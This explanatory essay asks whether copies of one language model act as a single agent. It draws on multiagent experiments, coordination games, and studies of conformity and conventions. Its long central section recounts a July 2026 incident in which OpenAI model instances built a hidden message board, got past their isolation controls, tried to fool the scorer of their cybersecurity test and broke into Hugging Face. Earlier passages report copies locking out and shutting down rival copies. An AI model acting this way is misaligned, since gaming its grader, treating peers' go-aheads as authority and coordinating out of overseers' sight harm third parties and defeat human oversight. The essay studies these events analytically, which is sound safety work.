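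Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much separate contexts can impair decisions by copies of one model. Groups of four copies chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one member favoured the better one. A single instance with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After a discussion, groups of most Claude models voted for the better option in only 17% to 36% of episodes, compared with about 85% for groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5. Each model had the same weights alone and in a group, so the groups did worse because the facts were divided among the copies, which then failed to pool them.

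Different tasks can divide copies even more sharply. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock rival accounts and shut down rival programs. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one copy had first locked the others out. Such conflict is a reason not to count the three copies as one agent.

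### Similar choices and joint choices

A choice is joint only if it depends in some way on what the others in the group do or on what the group needs. Two strangers who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain aren't choosing jointly, because each would have done the same if the other had stayed at home. A tester can check for this dependence in a swarm by changing one copy's choice and seeing whether the other copies change theirs. If one searcher drops the question of winter range and another picks it up, their choices are connected. The other searchers' choices won't change if they were all going to research winter range anyway.

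Copies of a model often make similar choices without making them jointly. When Anthropic started 30 copies at once on building a game, 18 each created a separate working version of the code under the same name. In another experiment, copies had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million. A single agent in control of all the copies would have made them take turns.

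Similarity helps copies coordinate when they all benefit from doing the same thing. Anthropic also had between three and eight copies compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had no direct channel, but they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay on what counts as an individual AI, suggests that similar systems could coordinate with even less contact. If a copy expects systems like itself to act in a certain way, that expectation is evidence that it will act that way too, and can become a reason to do so. The sellers' behaviour is only weak evidence for this, because they could see and follow each other's prices.

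### Two players with one goal

Even a common goal doesn't guarantee a joint choice, so a planner and its searchers might keep using a clumsy format. An appendix to Jørgensen and colleagues' paper demonstrates this with two players who each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff. In the bus system, the players might be two copies choosing a format for their findings, where 0 is plain text and 1 is a table that the planner can use more easily.

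| Payoff to both | Copy 2 chooses 0 | Copy 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under best response, each copy takes the other's choice as given. If copy 2 uses plain text, copy 1 gets a payoff of 1 by doing the same and 0 by switching, so it stays with plain text. The same is true for copy 2. Both using plain text (choice 0) is therefore stable, even though both choosing 1 is also stable and worth twice as much.

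A single agent choosing for both copies would have only one solution, in which both choose 1. A valid single-agent model must have the same solutions as the detailed model, but the detailed model has an extra one. The single-agent model predicts a payoff of 2, while the real pair may stay at a payoff of 1. So two copies that each best-respond to the other don't form a collective agent here, even though they want exactly the same thing.

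The result changes if the players use what Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality, where each assumes that the other will make the best response to its choice. Each player then expects the other to match its choice, for a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0 and 2 if it chooses 1. Both therefore choose 1, as the single-agent model predicts. To use this rule, each player must know who else is an agent and what they want. This may be easier for copies of one model than for strangers, since each copy could start by asking what it would want in the other's place.

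The philosopher Natalie Gold and the economist Robert Sugden reach the same outcome differently in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), where they argue that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. In team reasoning, each member asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions and does its own part. A first mover still asks what it should do itself and predicts how the other will react.

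The difference matters when interests conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A first mover expects the other to defect whatever it does, so it defects too, whereas a team reasoner cooperates. When Anthropic had copies play this game repeatedly and let them communicate, sharing weights evidently didn't make them reason as a team. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

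Neither rule solves every coordination problem. If both formats were worth 2, either would be a sensible choice, so two players could still pick different ones. Copies that had read the same text would probably pick the same format and succeed. But if the copies had to search different databases, they would both search the same one because they are so similar.

First movers also do badly when their partner malfunctions. Suppose a fault leaves copy 2 stuck on plain text. A first mover would still choose the table, expecting copy 2 to follow, and the pair would get nothing. A single agent with one output stuck on plain text would settle for plain text in the other. The mapping in the appendix doesn't capture this difference, because it only translates interventions that fix both copies' choices together.

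### Ten copies guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a game in which identical behaviour usually fails. Each copy guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

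Suppose ten instances must guess numbers that add up to 137, and each guesses the midpoint of the range that remains. They all start with 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. Then they all guess 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. A few rounds later they find that 13 is too low and 14 is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group will swing between 130 and 140. To reach 137, the instances have to make different guesses, for example with three guessing 13 and seven guessing 14.

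Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt added a short biography for each instance, such as one of a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt kept the biographies and also told each instance to consider what the others might guess and complement them.

To find out whether the groups were more than collections of separate players, Riedl measured *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. Imagine a lamp that is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, looking at one tells you nothing about the lamp, but looking at both tells you everything. Riedl measured how much of this kind of information each pair's current guesses carried about the pair's next guesses.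 For the group as a whole, the measure was

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

V_t is the amount by which the group's total misses the target in round t. X_{k,t} is instance k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the data because short records can contain patterns by chance.

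About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy on the pairwise measure (37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt). Only about 3.5% did on the group measure, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at that threshold. Tests that combined all 600 groups were highly significant on both measures. The evidence therefore supports a tendency across many groups, but it would be hard to tell from one group's record whether that group had it.

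The guesses of three instances, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt. More groups under that prompt also contained instances that differed consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of instances into an integrated group. But the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that several instances' guesses have in common) predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both.

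Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups for each combination.

| Groups that found the target | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For three of the four models, biographies alone worked better than biographies with an instruction to think about the others. The choice of biographies made no detectable difference in the GPT-4.1 experiment, so they may help simply by making the copies behave differently from one another. In an earlier round of 7,150 games, groups succeeded more often when Riedl raised the setting that makes a model's outputs more random, which fits this explanation. Thinking about the others could even do harm. Some Qwen3 instances found that 8 was too low and 9 too high, did not account for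 the other players' changed guesses, and reasoned in circles until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess.

Synergy is evidence that the parts of a group are integrated, but it doesn't show that the group has a goal. The groups with the plain prompt had synergy but showed no sign of settling on a common course. The three copies fighting over a programming language might also score highly, since what happened next depended on what all of them had just done. Conversely, ten copies that carried out the same instruction in the same way could pursue one goal with hardly any synergy. A test for a goal would need an obstacle, such as a change of target halfway through. Even if a group recovered from it, the goal would be one that Riedl had already written into every member's prompt.

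### Forty-five copies search for flaws

Anthropic tested cooperation on practical work by having 45 instances look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each instance had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could post on a shared forum. Nobody assigned them roles. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate instance decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran instances that worked alone, each on a section of code chosen in advance.

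| Claude Mythos Preview | Swarm | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic judges the swarm and the solo instances comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core parts of the projects. The swarm seems three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the solo instances were told to look in the core parts, and about half of the swarm's discoveries were outside them. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so they worked better as complements than as substitutes.

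The swarm's advantage may have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Separating this effect from that of cooperation would require 45 instances with the same freedom but no forum. There are some signs that the forum mattered, since the instances built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw despite having identical prompts. But Anthropic points out that they didn't directly rely on one another's work. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on. A message board also connected the instances in the July 2026 incident, which the next section examines.

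Cooperation was harder when the copies' work depended on one another. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 copies spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and most never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only copies of Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one copy as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. How well copies work together thus depends on the model, and we can infer very little from their shared weights alone.

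### Trunks, roots and cuttings

Kulveit takes his title from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. If someone cuts one trunk down, the others remain standing, so each looks like an individual. Yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit thinks both descriptions are useful, and that it is similarly hard to say whether AI systems are one individual or many.

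Kulveit lists several things that could count as the individual. It could be one conversation, which lasts only as long as its context, or the weights behind all the conversations. It could be a lineage of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It could also be the character, since the same weights can produce different characters and further training could probably recreate a character on different weights. He also considers all of today's AI systems together, because similar training might lead them to act alike without planning to.

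The comparison with Pando is helpful partly because it shows how copies of a model differ from aspen trunks. The trunks share both genes and roots. Copies of a model share something like genes, but nothing passes between them unless the scaffold provides a channel, such as a shared forum or folder, to serve as the roots. Without a channel, they resemble cuttings from Pando planted in separate gardens, a case Kulveit raises himself.

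The right candidate depends on what one wants to predict. The weights are the best guide to mistakes that all the copies will make, and they would have helped to predict the 18 identical names. They would have been a poor guide to who fought whom over the programming language, because that depended on each instance's task. The lineage matters for goals that outlast any one model, as goals kept in stored notes can.

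One reader's reply to *The Pando Problem* proposes treating the scaffold as another kind of individual. Its parts may run on different models, but they leave notes and instructions for later instances, which makes the whole more like an organisation. This description fits the bus-report system better than any candidate on Kulveit's list. On this view, a system built on five models could be a single agent, and two systems could be separate agents even if they share the same weights.

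Another reply, which Claude wrote from a reader's notes, compares copies to the halves of a brain after surgeons have cut the connection between them. The halves still largely cooperate, which the reply suggests is because they developed together. A model that learned to hand parts of a task to copies of itself might likewise learn to act as part of a larger agent, and might still do so when a developer set one copy to check another. Kulveit has a similar worry about safety schemes that pit AIs against each other. He invites readers to make their two hands fence with toothpicks, which tends to produce a staged fight.

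Copies of a current model can work against one another, as they did when they sabotaged each other over a programming language. But those copies had directly conflicting tasks, and asking one copy to review another's work does not create that conflict.

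## Were the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 one agent?

In July 2026, about 700 instances, nearly all of them copies of one OpenAI model, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The most detailed account of how they organised themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes the instances' motives and organisation in enough detail for others to try to decide whether they formed one agent, though that wasn't the investigation's purpose.

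### A thousand instances with the same problem

The instances were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in parallel, each with its own task. Some had small token budgets, while others had enough tokens to run for days. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could never lead to the data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the instances later discussed with one another were among these 198.

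On the evening of 8 July, an instance with an impossible task found a place where other instances could read its notes, and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. During this time, they bypassed the controls that isolated them and looked for ways to subvert the grading. Of the instances that joined the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

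Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But some instances had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out from its systems how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the answers they already had would have passed, and days of further effort could not improve any instance's score.

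### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the instances' reasoning. To check that little was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93 and estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

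Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Sol was an awkward choice because it had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the viewpoint of the instance it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the instances coordinated. The report may therefore overstate the evidence for a collective agent.

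They also had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI also set the period covered, which formally began on 26 June. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the window given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the instances were still active on 19 July.

### An aim that nobody assigned

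The instructions told each instance to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. So the instances themselves came up with the aim of understanding and fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had Sol examine the reasoning of 100 instances that joined the attack during the hour when the most instances joined.

| Reason for joining | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
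| A solution to the task, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another instance, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the instance had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most had several reasons. Sol labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

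The 97 out of 100 instances that shared an aim could each have arrived at it alone, since they were copies of one model, stuck on impossible tasks and misled by the same paper. The shared aim therefore doesn't show that they were a single agent. Relatively few joined because another instance had assigned them work or because they wanted to help. The way they organised the work is harder to explain as a coincidence.

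About ten hours after the first message, an instance arrived with the same task as the founder of the board and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new instance delegated work, sending hundreds of assignments over the following days. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Recipients often passed parts of their work on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled instances had received work that originated with the new instance. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack.

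Early on 11 July, one instance found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. Many instances took separate "lanes", which they could only do by paying attention to what the others were doing. A crowd merely reacting to the same news might all have rushed to do the same job, like the copies in Anthropic's game-building experiment that each created a working version under the same name.

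The instances also invented rules that let an instance ask others to hold off, veto a plan, or declare itself the owner of a shared file. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, since only the owner was supposed to write to it. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when it received no veto. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and held off writing to the file itself.

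On 13 July, after one instance accidentally posted under another's name, some instances began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 instances had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The system depended on readers checking the signatures, and at least one reader followed an instruction without checking.

### Instances that gave up their own task

The group could learn some things only if an instance risked its own run. Submitting an answer ended a run, so an instance that learned something about the scorer by submitting could no longer use it, although the others could. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to persuade instances with little budget left to run experiments for the others' benefit. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs. One tried a risky experiment at another instance's urging and never reported back, and the rest warned one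 another not to repeat it.

We would expect the parts of a single agent to accept losses so that others can gain, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. An instance that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to reject it whatever it did next. One poisoned instance still had a very large budget and was reluctant to stop early, but it eventually agreed when others urged it to: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A purely selfish instance in that position would have had no strong reason to refuse, and a single agent controlling the whole group would have used up its least promising parts first. Cases like this therefore don't help us choose between the two descriptions.

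An instance that called itself 49903 is more informative because it believed that it could still pass. It had thought of one of these experiments, and others had tried it. Near the end of its run, it prepared a more ambitious version but removed it minutes before submitting. In its reasoning, it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the likely benefit at less than 5%. It gave most weight to its own result. If, purely for illustration, the experiment had lowered 49903's chance of passing by 20 percentage points and raised the chances of 200 other instances by one point each, a single agent that cared equally about every result would have run it, giving up 0.2 passes on average to gain two.

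Self-interest doesn't fully explain the instances' behavior either. They regularly shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, even though an instance could have let others do the general research while it worked on its own problem. Some reasoned explicitly about helping their "peers". The instances seem to have given some weight to one another's success, but separate agents can do that too, so it doesn't make them one agent.

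A few instances came closer to team reasoning. One reasoned that it should "obey collective" and promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another instance pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first instance's later reasoning suggests that it ran the experiment, but the investigators aren't sure.

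### Refusals, broken holds and a sudden drop in activity

The rules often failed. One instance proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint from an instance whose work was stuck behind another's jobs because the other had ignored requests to pause. Instances also sometimes duplicated work without noticing, and two apparently invented personal mailboxes independently within hours of each other.

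Some instances read the board, concluded that the others were hacking real systems, refused to take part, and left. According to OpenAI, some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In most cases, though, ethical doubts had little effect. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six instances that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Approval from another instance could override such doubts. One instance paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that it had no authority to harm them. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some instances accepted posts on the board as authorisation, although none of them had the authority to give it. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns behind the incident.

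In another case, an objection on the board stopped a plan. An instance with access to someone's email account considered writing to a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first instance complied. Judging by its handle, the instance that objected was the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers.

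At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the instances stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down. They included all eleven that Sol had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. This drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped with them. The attack had also produced little of use against the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining instances.

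The effort continued on 13 July, when the remaining instances turned back to OpenAI's systems and the instance that had introduced signatures became an important coordinator. Instances that arrived later rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures too. Individual coordinators were evidently replaceable, at least for some purposes.

### Which facts need the individual instances?

Nobody in July ran the controlled interventions that the formal test of agency requires, but the record allows a rougher comparison of two descriptions. In the simple one, a single agent wants its instances to pass and believes that the scorer is strict. In the rival one, many instances read the same board, and each cares mostly about its own task and somewhat about the others'.

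| What happened | One agent | Many instances |
|---|---|---|
| The group kept working for days after it had the answers | predicted | predicted, because they shared the same mistaken belief |
| Hundreds switched to Hugging Face within hours | predicted | predicted, because they read the same news |
| Instances divided the work and respected many of the holds | predicted | predicted only if they also adjust to one another |
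| Poisoned instances volunteered for risky experiments | predicted | predicted, because they had little to lose |
| 49903 withdrew its experiment | not predicted | predicted |
| Instances overwrote one another's work | not predicted | predicted in general, but not who would do it |
| Some instances left, and a few obstructed the others | not predicted | explained only by their individual reasoning |

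Both descriptions explain the instances' behavior better than an account based only on the instructions and the real scorer. On that account, the instances should have submitted their answers and stopped. What they did over the following days makes sense only if we also consider what they believed about the scorer, as Dennett's intentional stance recommends. But that belief could belong equally well to one agent or to 1,200.

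The single-agent description makes it easier to predict where most of the effort would go next. On 10 July, an observer could have asked what an agent trying to outwit the scorer still needed to know, and guessed that it would seek more information from outside. The description is much less useful for predicting whether a particular dangerous step would go ahead, because that could depend on which instance happened to read a request first, as the email shows.

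A smaller group may pass the test more easily. The team with the missing file had a common plan, an agreed owner and a way to replace the owner in an emergency. Treating that team as one agent trying to keep the file in place would let us predict the countdown and the replacement without knowing which teammate would act. The 1,200 instances as a whole had nothing comparable to unite them. Most of the tens of thousands of instances that OpenAI had launched never took part, so sharing weights wasn't enough to make an instance a member of the group.

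Instances had built a different message board earlier, during training in May, and OpenAI erased it in early July when it rebuilt the affected software. New instances built another the day after testing resumed. No messages had survived for them to follow, so the first group's plans were gone, even though the event looks like a whole group recovering from an obstacle. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to improvise a channel when they didn't have one. According to OpenAI's technical report, training then reinforced this behaviour. The tendency to form a group had therefore survived in the weights.

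Differences between the two models support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that a simple search linked to the board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. If these rough figures are right, about 30% of Sol's instances on the board joined the attack, compared with around 60% for the internal model. Different budgets or starting times could also explain the gap.

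### OpenAI's and Cotra's readings

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" going on the offensive without authorisation. The word "collective" leaves open how unified the group was, and OpenAI's shorter account says that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". It also reports that some instances stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access and information that might help the group. This is a stronger claim than saying the instances helped one another, because an instance that has abandoned its original task can't be serving the group merely as a means to completing that task.

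The two investigations differ somewhat on what the instances were seeking. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the search for information about the scorer. Most of the 100 recruits wanted both. The difference still affects what a single-agent description would predict. An agent looking for solutions should lose interest once convinced that its tasks are impossible, as many of the instances already were, while an agent trying to deceive the scorer would keep going.

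Cotra's personal assessment is considerably more alarmed. Before the investigation, she had expected to find a few instances that had escaped separately, or one that had started several workers. To her, the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027 the most capable systems will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A swarm running such an operation might then recruit newer models and try to align them with its own interests.

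That scenario requires a group whose interests outlast its members. The incident offers some support for it, since the founder passed its work to a successor and later arrivals quickly joined projects already under way. But most of those recruits already had the group's problem, a test they couldn't pass. A hidden swarm would have to win over models that didn't have that problem. This might not be very difficult, since one instance put aside its doubts when a stranger posted a go-ahead, but it probably wouldn't always succeed, since others read the board and left.

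## How do objectives arise that no call was given?

Nobody told OpenAI's instances to fool the scorer, but each could have decided to by itself. More strangely, a group might pursue something that none of its members was told to pursue or would pursue alone. Several experiments with groups of language models seem to have produced such "emergent goals", but people use that phrase for three different things, only one of which is an objective.

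### Bias, drift and steering

Suppose the bus-report system is a swarm of a hundred searchers with a shared folder, and nearly all the winter-range figures in the folder come from bus manufacturers. The searchers could share a bias, so that each would pick manufacturers' figures if it worked alone, and the folder just adds up their choices. The swarm could also have drifted into a stable outcome. The searchers might have picked various sources on their own, but the first few entries happened to come from manufacturers and later searchers copied what they saw. Or the swarm could be steering towards manufacturers' figures, so that if something reduces their share, the swarm restores it.

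A perturbation test can tell these apart. The tester first runs one searcher alone, with an empty folder and then with various made-up folders, because some preferences appear only in response to what others have done. Next, the tester lets the swarm settle, replaces most of the folder's entries with test results from other towns, and lets the searchers carry on. The change has to be large because after a small one, most of the folder would still show the old pattern, and even a swarm that only copies would return to it.

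| | One searcher alone | The swarm after a large push |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | favours manufacturers' figures | returns to manufacturers' figures |
| Drift | copies whatever the folder contains | stays where the tester pushed it |
| Steering | shows no such preference | returns to manufacturers' figures |

Only steering is a system-level objective. A shared bias can also bring the swarm back to the same outcome, but then the preference is already in each call, where a tester can find it and a developer can correct it. A swarm that has drifted has no objective, because if it had drifted the other way, it would have settled on the opposite outcome just as firmly.

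Steering comes in degrees. The report that always returned to about twelve pages passes the test, but only as a thermostat would. Two fixed rules correct its length, and removing either one would end the correction. A tester can gauge the degree of steering by also blocking the usual means of correction, for example by taking the manufacturers' websites offline. If the swarm then got the same figures from bus dealers, the case for calling it an agent would be much stronger.

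### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly language models follow a majority of their peers. In each simulation, 50 instances each held one of two opinions. At every step, the program picked one instance at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The instance had no memory, and the prompt didn't include its previous opinion. The study covered nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

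They summed up the state of a group in one number, m, which is the share of instances backing opinion A minus the share backing opinion B. It is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost every model and pair, one formula gave the probability that an instance would choose A:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly an instance follows the majority, and h measures the instance's own leaning, with positive values favouring A. Physicists use the same formula for the tiny magnets in a piece of iron, which tend to line up with one another and with any outside magnetic field.

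Suppose that β is 2 and that 45 instances support B and only 5 support A, so m is −0.8. If h is 0.2, a slight leaning towards A, the next instance has an 8% chance of choosing A. If all 50 chose with that probability, about four would support A, so the majority for B sustains itself even though every member leans the other way. If h is 0.4, the chance is 17%, which would produce about eight supporters of A. That makes A more likely for the instances that choose next, and the group eventually moves over to A. The dividing line between the two cases is

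h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. A group can stay trapped on the opinion that its members lean against if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than h_c. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment". To check the prediction, they took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the instances on the side they leaned against. The line correctly separated the pairs for which the groups stayed there from those for which they returned. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the trapped region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

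The option a group settled on could therefore depend on how many of its instances started with it. Gemma groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on the first. When 35 of the 50 instances started with the second, some runs settled on each option, and when 45 did, virtually all runs settled on the second.

The researchers also ran almost exactly the push that the perturbation test requires. They added 35 stubborn members, which never changed their opinion, to a Gemma group that had settled on gender self-identification, and later removed them. The group switched to the other opinion and stayed there. This is drift rather than steering, since the outcome depended on the last strong push. They did the same with renewable against non-renewable energy, using 225 stubborn members, but the group went back to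 renewable energy after they were removed. Shared bias, not steering, brought it back, because each instance leaned towards renewable energy strongly enough that no majority on the other side could last.

Drift can still be dangerous. For some pairs, an attacker could tip a group by temporarily adding members equal to less than 10% of its size. The attacker might not need extra members, because an instance responds only to the opinions it sees, and a very active minority can look like a majority. A single model working alone would also be vulnerable if someone showed it a made-up list of peers.

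The S-shaped response persisted across five versions of the prompt and group sizes from 20 to 500, although changing the wording could move a particular pair into or out of the trapped region. In larger groups, the models' own leaning tended to weaken while the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew, so large groups may be easier to trap. But the models had no arguments or facts to consider, and they ran with little or no extended reasoning. An instance choosing after it sees 45 votes for pasta has little else to go on, so searchers that can check a figure might conform less. "Misaligned" means only that a group went against its members' own leaning, and neither answer is aligned in itself for pizza and pasta or for many of the political pairs.

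### Conventions nobody chose

A group can also agree when no member can see the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 instances meet in random pairs. In each meeting, both instances named a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a game between two players and included the results of the instance's last five meetings. It never mentioned a larger group, so no instance had been asked to help create a convention. In all four models tested, the whole group still settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200.

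Some of these conventions simply reflected a bias the instances shared. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, every group settled on A, which single instances overwhelmingly chose as their first move. Between Q and M, however, instances of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third move, the figure was 56.3%. Instances nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after one failure, but after two failures they treated the letters differently. After failing with M and then Q, an instance chose M next in 85% of cases. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. The group then magnified this difference, because every match on M made M more likely in later meetings.

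The researchers tested how firm a convention was by filling every instance's memory with one letter and adding members that always used the other. The group switched once these committed members made up 2% to 67% of it, depending on the model and the letter. The experiment shows that committed members could overturn a convention, but because they never left, it doesn't show whether the group would have returned to it.

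Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q, the weaker letter, abandoned it for M without any committed members to push them. This reflects a bias that the instances share, which appears only when they have a history. Flint Ashery and colleagues found it by giving a single instance made-up histories. The result looks more like steering than the others do because no instance preferred M on its first move. A test with only an empty folder would miss the bias, so the perturbation test has to include folders with made-up histories as well.

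Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups organised themselves, because the models may have reproduced what their training data contained about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that all the models they queried responded as if they had only one partner. If every instance had kept to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised strategy also does not explain why Llama 3.1 would abandon a letter that was working.

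The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since nothing in the literature on these games would favour M over Q, but less convincing about the tendency to agree, which the models may well have learned in training. Where the tendency came from doesn't affect the result of a perturbation test, but it matters for predicting how a swarm will behave on a task nobody has written about.

### What changes with numbers

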